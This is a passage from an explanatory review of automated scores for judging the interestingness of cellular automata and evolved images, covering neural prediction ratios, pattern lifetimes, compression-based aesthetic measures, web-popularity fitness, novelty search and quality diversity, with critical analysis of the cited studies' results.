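μ<sub>τ</sub> = *L*(*T*) / *L*(*T* + τ).

Suppose static covers 30% of a grid at time *T* and 60% of it later. The network learns that a cell in blank surroundings is blank, but it can do no better than chance inside the static. Its loss is about 0.33 at first and 0.66 later, so the ratio is 0.5. Suppose a second grid, of gliders and oscillators, also gives a loss of 0.33 at time *T*. If the automaton keeps making the same kinds of shape, what the network learned still applies as they move, and the ratio stays near 1. Compressed length at time *T* might not distinguish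 the two grids.

The ratio does less well in some other cases. The values below follow from the formulas, assuming a large grid and a compressor that finds every repeat.

| What happens on the grid | Compressed length | Joint compression | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random pattern, copied or shifted at every step | Highest | About 2 | 1 |
| New static over the whole grid at every step | Highest | About 1 | Just under 1 |
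| Static spreading over a blank grid | Middle | About 1 | Well under 1 |
| Gliders on a quiet background | Middle | Between 1 and 2 | About 1 |
| A pattern that nearly vanishes between the two measurements | Near zero by the end | About 1 | Very high |

It is hard to tell whether a grid already full of static will score below 1, since the network can learn nothing useful from either state. It probably will, because a network with up to a few thousand adjustable weights fits chance patterns in the state it trained on, and these don't recur. In practice, the great majority of low-scoring automata were disordered. A frozen grid scores exactly 1, whatever pattern is on it.

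The last row of the table matters most when optimizing this score, because the ratio has no upper limit. If a pattern almost dies out soon after time *T*, the later state is nearly blank, so almost any predictor gets it right and the denominator shrinks towards zero. Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov ranked only random rules, which will seldom have this timing, but mutation and selection could well find rules that do.

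### The test against human labels

To test whether the scores match people's judgments, the researchers needed a sample that contained some interesting rules. They used square grids with three-valued cells and eight neighbours, where a rule is a table of 3<sup>9</sup> = 19,683 entries. If a program picks each entry uniformly at random, the three values are almost equally common, and more than 99% of the rules are completely disordered. The researchers therefore first drew the proportions of the three values at random, for example 10%, 50% and 40%, and then filled in the table to match. About a tenth of the rules made this way were interesting.

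The test set has 500 such rules, labelled by hand. Forty-six were labelled "interesting", meaning that a viewer could see non-trivial structures.

The main measure of agreement is average precision, which is calculated from a ranking of all 500 rules by score. For each interesting rule, it takes the share of interesting rules among those ranked at or above it, then averages these 46 shares. If a list of five rules has its two interesting ones in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking of this test set would get roughly 46/500, or 0.09.

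The neural score reached 0.54. It was lowest, at 0.36 to 0.39, when the network's input covered only the eight nearest neighbours, and it improved with wider inputs, up to a radius of about three cells. The delay between the two measurements (5, 50 or 300 steps) made little difference. The lookup table scored between 0.07 and 0.10, no better than a random ordering.

With a radius of three cells and a delay of five steps, the ten highest-scoring rules in this sample were all interesting, and the top 100 contained 41 of the 46 interesting rules. A random 100 would contain about nine. The average precision is still only 0.54 because ranks 11 to 100 hold 31 interesting rules and 59 dull ones. The score would be a useful filter for someone willing to look through a hundred automata.

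The researchers also turned the scores into yes-or-no classifiers, which they fitted on 70% of the rules and tested on the other 30% (150 rules). For compressed length, they fitted two thresholds and classified a rule as interesting if its length fell between them. The right-hand column gives the whole numbers consistent with the published accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy | Rules correct out of 150 |
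|---|---|---|
| Answer "no" every time | 0.90 | 135 |
| Compressed length | 0.913 | 137 |
| Lookup table | 0.926 | 139 |
| Neural score | 0.953 | 143 |

An accuracy of 0.913 is only slightly better than the 0.90 a program can get by answering "no" for every rule, since only about one rule in ten is interesting. Compressed length classified two more rules correctly than this baseline, and the neural score classified eight more. Another random split could easily change differences this small.

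The lookup table score was useless for ranking rules, yet it classified them more accurately than compressed length did. This may be luck, or it may be that interesting rules cluster at middling scores, which a classifier can pick out but a ranking can't put first. Ranking matters more for evolutionary search because selection always takes the highest scorers. The paper gives no average precision for compressed length.

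The test's results may look better than a fresh trial's would, for several reasons. The researchers chose the ratio *L*(*T*)/*L*(*T* + τ) because it did better on their experimental data than other combinations of the two losses, and the figure of 0.54 is the best of 15 settings on the same 500 rules. They also chose by eye which automata to illustrate, taking three two-valued rules from the 20 highest scorers among 1,700 and the three-valued ones from the top 30 of 2,500. The pictures, many of which show gliders that arise spontaneously, show that some high scorers are attractive, but not how many of the 30 were dull. The Game of Life ranked in the top 1%, but only in runs that didn't end in a frozen grid.

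The 2019 paper calls the labels "our labeling". Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, adds that five people labelled the rules by majority vote. The thesis doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they were the paper's authors, and it doesn't report how often they disagreed. The labellers answered a fairly narrow question, since a viewer can see a non-trivial structure in a pattern and still not care to watch it.

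### The reported user study

In *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2021) write that the neural score correlated well with "a user study for interesting automata". They don't describe the participants or the result, and they cite the 2019 paper, which contains no user study apart from the 500 labels. Cisneros repeats the sentence in the thesis with the same citation. The "user study" is therefore very probably the same labelled test, in which five people voted on 500 rules and the average precision was 0.54 at best, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

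The 2021 paper relies heavily on the score. It is about coarse-graining, which shrinks a large grid by replacing each block of cells with a single cell, so that people can see patterns too big to notice otherwise. Cisneros and colleagues sampled 3,600 rules with three or four values per cell and kept the 100 highest scorers. They ran these on grids of 4,096 by 4,096 cells, shrank the grids eightfold and scored them again. After simple averaging, 19.3% of the rules still counted as interesting. The figure was 82.4% for a method that marks rare blocks and 84.2% for one that uses a small neural network to summarise each block.

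In these percentages, "interesting" means scoring above the cut-off, and no person rated the shrunken grids. The ordering is plausible, because averaging erases thin lines that the other methods preserve in the illustrations. But a method that happened to produce high-scoring textures would have done just as well.

Their pictures also suggest that people's judgment of an automaton may depend on how it is drawn. Elementary rule 18 looks close to random when drawn cell by cell, but filtering the same run reveals wandering boundaries between regions of different texture. A panel might call the rule dull if it saw only the unfiltered picture, but not if it saw the filtered one.

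### Finite lifetimes

The scores so far measure how well a pattern can be compressed or predicted. A much simpler score counts the steps until the pattern dies. Stephen Wolfram's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (Wolfram Institute, 2024) uses this score as the fitness function in a minimal model of biological evolution. The automaton is a single row of cells, each in one of three colours, and starts with one non-blank cell. A pattern dies when the whole row is blank. Patterns that never die count as failures, which keeps chaotic rules from winning.

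The search is a hill climb that starts from a rule under which everything dies immediately. Each step changes one entry of the rule table, out of 52 possible changes. Runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps, with elaborate shapes that often built progressively on one idea. The search had to accept changes that left the lifetime the same. When Wolfram required every change to increase the lifetime, the three-coloured search improved only once before it stopped. Most of a successful run consists of long plateaus on which the rule table keeps changing but the lifetime does not increase.

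This score should lead to elaborate patterns because simple ones tend either to die quickly or to repeat for ever. To produce a pattern that lasts several hundred steps and then stops, a rule needs something like a clock, and in small rule spaces Wolfram could check that no simple alternative exists. He searched all of the roughly 2 billion two-coloured rules that use cells up to two away on each side. About 75 million give finite lifetimes, and all the longest-lived patterns are intricate.

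The exhaustive search also establishes the highest score in the space, a lifetime of 308 steps, which a hill climb normally can't do. Wolfram remarks that the rule with this lifetime behaves in an apparently random way and then happens to die out, while a lower-scoring rule, with a lifetime of 151 steps, looks almost designed for the purpose. The number of rules with a given lifetime falls roughly as a power law with an exponent of about 3.5, which confirms that lifetimes have a heavy tail. In the larger three-coloured space, a directed random search found a pattern that lasts 10,863 steps, alternating between periodic and seemingly random stretches with no sign that it will end.

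No general procedure can decide whether a pattern will ever die, so a program has to stop after a set number of steps and treat the lifetime of any pattern still alive as infinite. A search that stopped after 10,000 steps would have given the record holder a score of zero because it was still alive. Another pattern became periodic only after 7,129 steps. In practice, the score can only measure lifetimes up to the limit, so the choice of limit determines which of the longest-lived patterns count.

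Wolfram tried other goals with the same method, and the results depended a good deal on the goal. Maximising the width of finite patterns produced many different mechanisms, while maximising the ratio of width to height produced essentially one. When he asked for a ratio as close to 3 as possible, the search usually found a correct but trivial pattern and occasionally an elaborate one. When he asked for a lifetime of exactly 50, searches over three-coloured rules mostly got stuck near the target, while searches over four-coloured rules usually reached it. This last result is relevant to the neural score because it suggests that a search in a large enough rule space can control quite closely when a pattern dies out.

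The evidence that the winners are interesting is mainly Wolfram's own reactions. He writes that the patterns look "lifelike and organic", and that several evolved rules mostly show class 4 behaviour when started from random rows. He made both judgements by eye, about patterns he bred himself, without a panel of viewers or a blind comparison with unselected rules.

Wolfram, in *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, kept the lifetime score and gave infinite patterns a fitness of zero. The Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* started instead with a specific target, a set output after 50 steps. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (October 2026), which takes its title from Darwin, Wolfram named this line of work "ruliobiology", the study of simple rules subject to adaptive evolution. He argues that endless varied forms are in a sense inevitable there, because selection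 acts on complex behaviour that simple rules generate anyway and that nobody can predict without running them. This argument does not establish whether other people would call the evolved patterns beautiful, which viewers would have to judge.

### Unpredictable endings and gliders

*Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (Davis and Bongard, 2022) bases a fitness function on Conway's wish for patterns with an unpredictable fate. The cells in its automata can take any value from 0 to 1. Two bell curves replace the Game of Life's rules for birth and survival, and evolution adjusts the centre and width of each.

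To score a rule, the program runs it from many starting grids and records which ones end up blank. It then trains three neural networks to predict that outcome from the starting grid. The fitness is the negative of their average accuracy, so a rule scores higher when the networks predict its outcomes less accurately.

The problem with accuracy in the labelled test is useful here. If 95% of grids survive, a network can be right 95% of the time by always answering "survives", so the rule scores poorly however subtle its behaviour. High fitness therefore requires a fairly even mix of survival and extinction. Davis and Bongard also tried scoring rules on this balance alone, using the squared difference between the share of grids that survive and one half. A rule under which dense grids live and sparse ones die could get a perfect score while being easy to predict, but this version needed less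 computing and tuning, and also led to rules that support gliders.

A second search looked for the gliders by keeping the rule fixed and evolving CPPNs that draw starting patterns. Fitness rose when a pattern's centre of mass moved, fell if its average cell value changed, and fell sharply if the pattern disappeared. As a check, Davis and Bongard ran this search on 17 automata from the Lenia family in which people had already found gliders, and it found gliders in all 17. It also found them in five new rules. The table gives the share of 128 random grids that were blank in the first and second 512 steps of a run, and the class the researchers assigned.

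| Rule | How it arose | Blank, first 512 steps | Blank, next 512 steps | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s613 | Selected for unpredictability | 0% | 0% | 3 or 4 |
| s7 | Selected for even survival | 58% | 98% | 1 |
| s11 | Selected for even survival | 2% | 2% | 4 |
| s643 | Selected for even survival | 0% | 0% | 3 or 4 |
| s113 | Random evolution | 1% | 1% | 2 |

Only s7 comes near an even split, and only for a while. The other selected rules almost always survive, so the balance they showed during selection didn't carry over to these grids, perhaps because the size or the starting patterns differed. One rule from random evolution, s113, also supports gliders. Without the success rates for selected and random rules, the experiment can't show that selecting for uncertain endings makes gliders more likely. The glider search is better supported because it could be checked against known answers.

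Davis and Bongard call their classes subjective and report no ratings from other viewers. They were also looking for something somewhat different from interestingness. They value gliders because a stream of them can carry information and collisions between them can act as logic gates, and they raise the possibility that continuous automata "merely appeal to human pareidolia and aesthetic sensibilities". A plain glider may therefore be a good result in a search for computing power even if it is too familiar to interest a viewer.

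### Resemblance to the Game of Life

One can search for automata similar to an admired example instead of defining what makes an automaton interesting. López-González and Rueda-Toicen (2014) did this with the Game of Life in *Search of Complex Binary Cellular Automata Using Behavioral Metrics*, searching among all rules for two-valued cells with eight neighbours.

They first rewrote each rule as the shortest equivalent formula of logical operations. They associated OR with growth, AND with decrease, and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with chaos. A cell that passed through unchanged or inverted counted as stable. Their program evaluated the formula for every possible neighbourhood and recorded the percentage of each behaviour, which gave a static profile of the rule. It then did the same for the neighbourhoods that occurred in runs from random grids, which gave a dynamic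 profile.

| Game of Life | Chaos | Decrease | Growth | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible neighbourhoods | 68.0% | 4.7% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Neighbourhoods that occur in runs | 13.4% | 75.2% | 11.4% | 0% |

The Game of Life's rule is mostly chaotic as written, but decrease dominates when it runs. López-González and Rueda-Toicen suggest that its complexity comes from islands of chaos surrounded by regions that die down. Their fitness function measures the distance between a candidate's two profiles and those of the Game of Life, and smaller distances score better. They also required zero stability. The Game of Life and any rule with the same percentages get the best possible score.

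With a population of 20 over 5,000 generations, the search produced about 10,000 different automata. The researchers evaluated the 1,000 closest to the Game of Life "qualitatively", which appears to mean by eye, and found gliders, blinkers and other complex behaviour in 300 of them. This rate is high compared with Packard and Wolfram's random samples, although those came from a different family of rules. The researchers didn't inspect the 9,000 or so more distant automata in the same way, so we can't tell how much the last stage of selection contributed to the 30% rate. The paper also didn't report ratings from independent judges.

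The most striking find was a rule under which a pattern copies itself within 91 steps. Its distance from the Game of Life is 21.3, while three other rules that the paper illustrates are at 9.3, 13.7 and 19.1. Most of that distance comes from decrease, which accounts for 91% of what happens in the rule's runs, compared with 75% in the Game of Life. López-González and Rueda-Toicen found the rule because they looked through a thousand candidates, whereas a program that returned only its closest match would have discarded it.

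## Complexity, beauty and popularity scores for evolved images

When a search maximises compressed size, static scores highest, in pictures as in cellular automata. Automated scores for evolved pictures therefore usually balance complexity against some opposing quality. The mathematician George Birkhoff proposed in 1933 that beauty is order divided by complexity, and the psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in 1971 that people prefer intermediate levels of complexity. Experiments have not clearly supported either idea. Birkhoff's formula implies that complexity reduces beauty, but Hans Eysenck's tests in the early 1940s suggested that order and complexity both add to it, as Machado, Romero and colleagues (2015) note in *Computerized Measures of Visual Complexity*. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella (2022), in *Complexity and Aesthetics in Generative and Evolutionary Art*, cite a finding that Berlyne's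 theory predicts preferences poorly.

### Complex to look at, easy to process

Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso, computer scientists at the University of Coimbra, put complexity in the numerator. In *All the Truth About NEvAr* (Machado and Cardoso, 2002), they suggest that people like images that are visually complex but easy for the brain to process. Their example is a fractal, which is full of detail but can be described by a short formula.

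They estimate both qualities with lossy compression, which saves space by storing an approximation of the image. The complexity of an image is

complexity = error / compression ratio,

where the error is the root mean square difference between the original pixels and the compressed ones, and the compression ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed size. An image is therefore complex if its compressed version is both inaccurate and large.

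Image complexity (IC) is the value for JPEG compression, which uses only local information. Processing complexity (PC) is the value for fractal compression, which describes parts of an image as altered copies of other parts and so benefits from self-similarity. Machado and Cardoso assume that fractal compression is closer than JPEG to how people process images. They admit that they lack experimental evidence for their view of beauty. The simplest form of the score is IC/PC.

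The table shows this calculation for four images. The blank image's errors must be zero, and the other errors and ratios are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Image | JPEG error and ratio | IC | Fractal error and ratio | PC | IC/PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0, very high | 0 | 0, very high | 0 | 0/0 |
| Random noise | 10, 2 | 5 | 40, 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Fractal | 8, 4 | 2 | 4, 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
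| Very faint self-similar texture | 0.4, 20 | 0.02 | 0.04, 40 | 0.001 | 20 |

Noise has the highest image complexity, but its processing complexity (PC) is also high because no part of it resembles any other, so the ratio is low. The fractal scores much higher, as intended. The blank image has no defined score, and the faint texture, which a viewer could hardly distinguish from the blank image, gets the highest score in the table because a ratio of two tiny numbers can be large. Setting a minimum PC of 0.25 fixes both problems. The faint texture then falls to 0.08, the blank image gets 0 and the fractal keeps its 4.

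### The formula in use

Machado and Cardoso's full formula measures processing complexity at a coarser level of detail (PC₀) and a finer one (PC₁), which stand for two moments in a viewer's inspection of the image:

fitness = IC<sup>*a*</sup> / [ (PC₀ · PC₁)<sup>*b*</sup> · ((PC₁ − PC₀)/PC₁)<sup>*c*</sup> ].

The last factor rewards images that don't become much harder to process as the viewer takes in more detail. They set *a*, *b* and *c* to 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and put an upper limit on IC and lower limits on PC₀, PC₁ and the difference between them. Romero, Machado and colleagues (2014) write in *Computing Aesthetics with Image Judgment Systems* that without such limits, the search might concentrate on one part of the formula and converge on white noise or pure white. The lower limits varied between experiments, so a person still had some control over the outcome.

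The paper also lists the complexity values of 16 pictures from a database of images its authors had bred by hand. IC varies by a factor of 5 among them, and PC₁ by a factor of 27. Without the limits, the formula mainly rewards simplicity, at least for these pictures, since the picture with the lowest IC gets the highest score (1.32) and the picture with the highest IC gets the lowest (0.58).

Machado and Cardoso ran the search on greyscale images with populations of 20 or 40, starting from random formulas. They wrote that the results "widely exceeded our expectations". They compared them with runs that assigned fitness at random, which converged on blank or noisy images. The fitness formula therefore does better than no selection, but only Machado and Cardoso judged how good the winning images looked.

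Romero and colleagues describe a program that used the formula to take Maitland Graves's Design Judgment Test, published in the 1940s. The test has 90 sets of two or three abstract designs, and the "right" answer in each set is the design that Graves and art teachers considered superior. The program chose the design with the highest value under the formula. It was right 64.9% of the time on average across all combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Random answers get 48.3%, and final-year fine-art graduates averaged 64.4% in a 1971 study. Romero and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the program judges as well as the graduates, since people may choose for other reasons and the test itself may not be valid. The designs were also made by hand, so the results don't show what happens when a search produces images specifically to score well.

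Romero and colleagues also mention a 2004 experiment in which a program used complexity estimates to predict which of two random images a user would prefer. Its success rate ranged from 34% to 75%, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Four ratios and a survey

Atkins, Klapaukh and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution of aesthetically pleasing images without human-in-the-loop*, wanted to validate this approach independently. They compared four fitness functions, all using the ratio of image complexity to processing complexity. They measured image complexity with either JPEG or Shannon entropy, which is high when an image uses many brightness values equally often. They measured processing complexity with either fractal compression or run-length encoding, which replaces a row of identical pixels with one value and a count. Each image came from three evolved programs, one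 per colour channel.

About 100 people rated images on a scale from 1 to 5 in a web survey. Atkins and colleagues concluded that all four functions could produce pleasing images, and that the functions differed in their aesthetic effect only once colour was introduced. The ratings are better evidence than the researchers' own impressions, but they are stronger evidence that these searches can produce pleasing pictures than that a higher ratio makes a picture more pleasing. If very different ways of estimating complexity lead to similarly pleasing greyscale images, much of the appeal may come from the image-drawing programs.

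Another reason for caution is that if a score simply divides an image's entropy by its number of runs, the best possible image is three equal stripes. An image with *k* runs has an entropy of at most log₂ *k*, so its score is at most (log₂ *k*)/*k*, which is largest at *k* = 3, where it is 0.53. Practical versions of the score may avoid this, but a survey of pictures from a short search would not show whether they do.

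### A style for each measure

The choice of formula does affect what the pictures look like. To isolate this effect, den Heijer and Eiben (2010), in *Comparing aesthetic measures for evolutionary art*, kept everything else in their search the same and changed only the fitness function. They used the simple IC/PC ratio and three other scores:

- Ross and Ralph's bell-curve score is high when the sizes of the colour changes across an image follow a normal distribution, as they do in many paintings.
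- The fractal score is highest for images with a fractal dimension of 1.35, a value that viewers had preferred in an earlier study. Fractal dimension measures how densely fine detail fills the image.
- The combined score is the average of the other three.

For each score, they made 10 runs of 10 generations with a population of 200 and kept the five fittest images from each run. They then picked nine of these 50 images by hand to show the variety.

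The ratio produced images in a 1960s pop-art style, with simple structures and often primary colours. The bell-curve images were abstract, with distinctive colour progressions, and many resembled the textures used in computer graphics. The fractal score favoured programs that used ready-made functions for drawing Mandelbrot and Julia sets. The combined score's images looked mostly like the bell-curve ones, because the bell-curve score tends to be larger and so dominates the average.

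The researchers also scored each group of images with all four measures. The table gives the averages.

| Images evolved for | IC/PC ratio | Bell curve | Fractal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC/PC ratio | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Bell curve | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Combined | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

On the first three measures, the highest average belongs to the images evolved for that measure. The combined score is an exception: images evolved for the bell curve alone averaged 0.199 on it, while images evolved for the combined score itself averaged only 0.081. Better images by that standard were available, so ten generations were probably too few. The zeros in the fractal column mean that none of the images evolved for another score had a dimension between about 1.1 and 1.6. (The formula as printed would give some credit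 over a much wider range, so the program probably used a narrower version.)

If all these scores measured beauty, the images that score highest on each should look more alike, or at least score well on the other measures. *Visual art inspired by the collective feeding behavior of sand-bubbler crabs* (2017) likewise concludes from earlier studies that such measures account for visual styles more than for aesthetic value in general.

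Some scores favour noise even though they don't measure complexity. *On Evolutionary Computer-Generated Art* (Machado and Romero, 2011) describes how Gary Greenfield evolved images together with a population of image filters. An image scored well if the filters changed it a lot, and a filter scored well if it changed the images very little. The images tended towards white noise, probably because almost any filter changes noise noticeably. However, no type of image dominated for long.

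### Web popularity as a score

In *Automated Evolution of Interesting Images*, Joshua Auerbach (2012) tried to use evidence of what people like instead of a theory of beauty. He evolved CPPNs that had the same inputs and colour outputs as Picbreeder's and produced images of 400 by 400 pixels. One fitness function was the number of results Google returned when the program submitted an image to its search-by-image service. Auerbach reasoned that images people find interesting are likely to exist on the web, where Google indexes them.

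When this number was the only objective, the runs tended to converge on single-colour images, though the colour differed between runs. Auerbach suggested that this happened because a search for one colour finds the many images that contain it, but he couldn't check because the details of Google's service are secret.

The number of search results may well indicate interest when people have already published the query image. If a photograph appears on 10,000 pages, many people have chosen to post it. Nobody has posted a newly evolved image, so its results can only reflect how many existing images resemble it. Each added detail probably reduces that number. If every distinct feature ruled out nine-tenths of the matches, an image with three features would have a thousandth as many as a plain one. Maximising the number of results would then remove the details that might interest someone.

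Auerbach's other fitness function was the size of the image after zlib compression. It produced dense, psychedelic patterns that he compared to 1960s concert posters. They did not look like random noise, presumably because CPPN images tend to be smooth whatever they are selected for, so the CPPN representation probably explains much of the result.

He then combined the two scores in two ways, first by multiplying them. This penalises plain images because they compress to almost nothing. At three bytes per pixel, an image of this size is 480,000 bytes, and zlib can reduce a single-colour one to roughly 500. A plain image would therefore need about a thousand times as many search results as an incompressible one to get the same product.

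The second was Pareto selection, which favours images that no other image beats on both scores. It doesn't require weighting bytes against search results, but it also keeps the extremes, such as a plain image with the most results. Its advantage is that a person can choose from the range of compromises between those extremes.

Auerbach found the images from both combinations artistically interesting and richer than a plain colour. But none of his methods produced images that looked as familiar as those people had bred on Picbreeder. He suggested adding keywords to the searches or running more evaluations, although Google limited the number of evaluations by blocking computers that sent queries too often. His evidence is a small selection of pictures in an extended abstract, without ratings from other viewers.

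### Ratings by artists and audiences

Later studies compared scores with ratings directly. *The Enigma of Complexity* (McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Lomas, 2021) used the artists' own ratings of two sets of greyscale images. One set contains 1,774 pictures of simulated growing forms, which Andy Lomas had evolved and rated from 0 to 10. The other contains 53 line drawings from a program by Jon McCormack. The table gives the scores' correlations with the artist's ratings. Structural complexity is the compressed size of an image after blurring it and reducing it to black, grey and white.

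| Measure | Lomas's forms | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| IC, measured with JPEG | 0.873 | 0.267 |
| Size after lossless compression | 0.757 | 0.218 |
| Structural complexity | 0.685 | 0.364 |
| Entropy of brightness | 0.634 | 0.209 |
| Number of contour lines | 0.537 | 0.565 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.284 | 0.456 |
| Closeness of fractal dimension to 1.35 | −0.389 | −0.457 |

The correlation of 0.873 is very high, but it is for IC alone, whereas Machado and Cardoso's theory requires dividing IC by processing complexity. It may also be somewhat inflated, because a rating of 0 could mean that the program had failed to grow a form. If the analysis included those cases, part of the correlation comes from the difference between empty and full pictures. The same measure did poorly on the line drawings. Den Heijer and Eiben had maximised closeness to a dimension of 1.35, but in both sets, images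 closer to that value tended to get lower ratings.

*Creative Discovery using QD Search* (2023) compared 14 measures with a third designer's preferences, and structural complexity had the highest correlation, at 0.72. In all of these studies, the researchers tried several measures and singled out the best, so the top figures would probably be somewhat lower on new images.

McCormack and Cruz Gambardella then showed 201 members of the public pairs of images from the same set and asked either which one they liked more or which was more complex, for a total of 5,341 comparisons. Lomas's ratings of his forms had a correlation of only 0.025 with the audience's liking, and McCormack's ratings of the line drawings had a correlation of 0.156. None of the computed measures had a correlation above 0.085 with liking in Lomas's set. McCormack and Cruz Gambardella conclude that neither the measures nor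 the artist can predict what an audience will like.

The figures for Lomas's forms are less reliable than they look. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each of his images appeared about once for each question. The researchers kept only the 252 images with more certain rankings, but an image could pass their threshold after just one or two comparisons under the chess-rating method they used. This much noise would hide a moderate correlation. However, the same procedure found a correlation of 0.407 between the audience's judgements of complexity and a JPEG-based measure, so it should also have detected a strong link with liking.

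The line drawings are better evidence, since each would have appeared about 34 times per question. Their brightness entropy correlated with liking at −0.467, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The audience tended to prefer drawings with lower entropy, so a search that maximised entropy would have moved towards drawings they liked less.

### Scores that help a person choose

McCormack and Cruz Gambardella consider these measures useful for rough filtering and ranking by an individual artist, but insufficient as fully autonomous fitness functions. For example, suppose a score has a correlation of 0.72 with an artist's taste, and both are normally distributed. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the candidates would lose only about 4% of the artist's favourite tenth and raise the share of favourites among the remaining images from 10% to 19%. But an autonomous run uses the same score to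 rank the very best candidates in every generation, so even a small bias can accumulate.

Bias also does less harm when a person makes the final choice. An artist who sees that one score produces pop-art shapes and another produces soft textures can use both for a wider selection and reject the dull images.

A score can even leave the judgment of beauty to the user. Kowaliw, Dorin and McCormack (2011), in *Promoting Creative Design in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested this with a program in which users bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The program looked for images whose mutated offspring differed from what it had already produced. It described each image by three numbers: the variation in hue, the variation in saturation and the entropy of brightness. It counted how many of 10 offspring fell in a region of this three-number space that contained none of 1,200 earlier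 samples.

Users consistently rated this version as more "creative" and "novel" than versions that used random search or a simpler measure of difference between images. The score was meant to provide these qualities, while the users themselves judged which images were pleasing.

Machado and Cardoso's program has a simpler aid, a filter that removes images with too little or too much image complexity (IC) before the user sees them. They found it quite efficient in the first few generations, when blank and noisy images are common. Their example keeps images with an IC between 1 and 10. These limits would have removed two of the 16 pictures they list from their own database, with ICs of 11.5 and 12.1, which they had thought worth keeping.

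## Rewarding novelty and learning progress

Compressed length, the IC/PC ratio and a pattern's lifetime all give a candidate the same score no matter how many similar candidates the search has already produced. But people tire of what they have seen before. Some researchers therefore reward a candidate if it differs from earlier ones, or if an observer learns something new from it.

### Novelty search

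Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search drops the goal from the fitness function. The program needs a description of each candidate's behaviour, usually a list of numbers *b*, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. It also keeps an archive of descriptions from earlier generations. In each generation it does the following:

1. It runs every candidate and records its description *b*.
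2. It finds the *k* descriptions closest to *b* in the archive and the current population.
3. It scores the candidate by the mean distance to them, ρ = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*b*, *b*<sub>*i*</sub>).
4. It breeds from the highest scorers and adds the most novel descriptions to the archive.

Without the archive, a population could abandon one kind of behaviour, lose all trace of it and later collect a reward for rediscovering it.

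The standard demonstration uses a simulated robot in a maze, and the robot's description is the point where it stops. Suppose the exit is at (3, 9), behind a wall, and the archive holds three robots that got stuck in the dead end below it, at (2, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 6). With *k* = 3, two new robots score as follows.

| Robot stops at | Distance to the exit | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5), in the dead end | 4.0 | 1.1 |
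| (8, 1), in an unexplored corridor | 9.4 | 7.4 |

A search that selects for closeness to the exit picks the robot in the dead end, while novelty search picks the one in the corridor. But once the archive holds (8, 1), (8, 2) and (7, 1), another robot that stops at (8, 1) has a novelty score of only 0.7, so selection shifts to robots that stop in less explored places.

Lehman and Stanley published the best-known version of this experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). In their harder maze, selection for closeness to the exit found a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search found one in 39 of 40. The maze was designed to be deceptive, so the result shows that novelty search can overcome deception when the description of behavior suits the task. Here the description is the robot's stopping point, which is only two numbers, and the walls limit their values. A search that keeps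 finding new stopping points will therefore eventually reach the exit.

### Choosing the description

Pictures and cellular automata have no such walls. Two random black-and-white grids of 64 by 64 cells differ in about 2,048 cells, whereas a glider and a square block on blank grids differ in at most nine. If the description is the list of cells, every new screen of static is far from all the earlier ones, so the search can keep getting high scores for static indefinitely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, argue more generally that when there are more possible objects than anyone could ever meet, a score for rarity depends entirely on how it groups or smooths them. So although the designer no longer has to define interestingness, they still have to decide which differences count.

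Wolper and Abraham ran into this problem in a 2015 student project on the Game of Life, *Evolving Novel Cellular Automaton Seeds Using Computational Pattern Producing Networks (CPPN)*. They evolved CPPNs that generate starting patterns, hoping to find structures that keep producing gliders. They described each candidate by its starting pattern rather than its final board, because two identical oscillators stopped at different points in their cycles would look like different behaviours. But the starting pattern doesn't show what the candidate does, so two patterns that both die out immediately can still count as very different.

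Wolper and Abraham compared novelty search with a search for high fitness, running each five times for ten generations. The fitness function rewarded patterns that took long to settle into a still state or a two-step cycle, and penalised live cells at the end. A lone glider gets almost the highest possible score, since it never settles and has only five live cells, and it won in 47 of the fitness search's 50 generations. The novelty runs produced five kinds of ending, and the fittest candidate was a complex oscillator in 10 of their 50 generations. These oscillators, the pulsar and the pentadecathlon, scored lower than a glider because they have more live cells. Both were already well known, and no glider-producing structure appeared.

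A designer can also build the description from things people already recognise. For example, they could list the structures they like in the Game of Life and score a world by how many types from the list it contains. The score could instead count every copy, or give each type log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n*) points for *n* copies.

| World | Copies | Types | Sum of log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
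| 1,000 gliders | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| A glider, a pulsar, a pentadecathlon and a block | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Counting types removes the incentive to fill the world with gliders. The logarithm only weakens it, since each doubling of the gliders adds about as much as a new type would. Whoever writes the list also has to decide what counts as a type. A glider takes 16 forms, counting its four directions and the four steps of its cycle. If two blocks ten cells apart count as a different structure from two blocks eleven cells apart, the supply of new types never runs out. A structure that isn't on the list scores nothing, even though the search was supposed to find new kinds of structure.

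### Quality diversity

Novelty search scores candidates only by how unusual they are, so a good candidate scores no higher than a poor one that is equally unusual. Quality-diversity methods also select for quality. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer picks a few measurable features and divides each into intervals, which creates a map of cells. The program keeps only the best candidate it has found for each cell.

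```
map = empty
repeat:
    c = mutate(a candidate picked at random from the map)
    cell = the cell that c's features fall into
    if cell is empty, or quality(c) > quality(its occupant):
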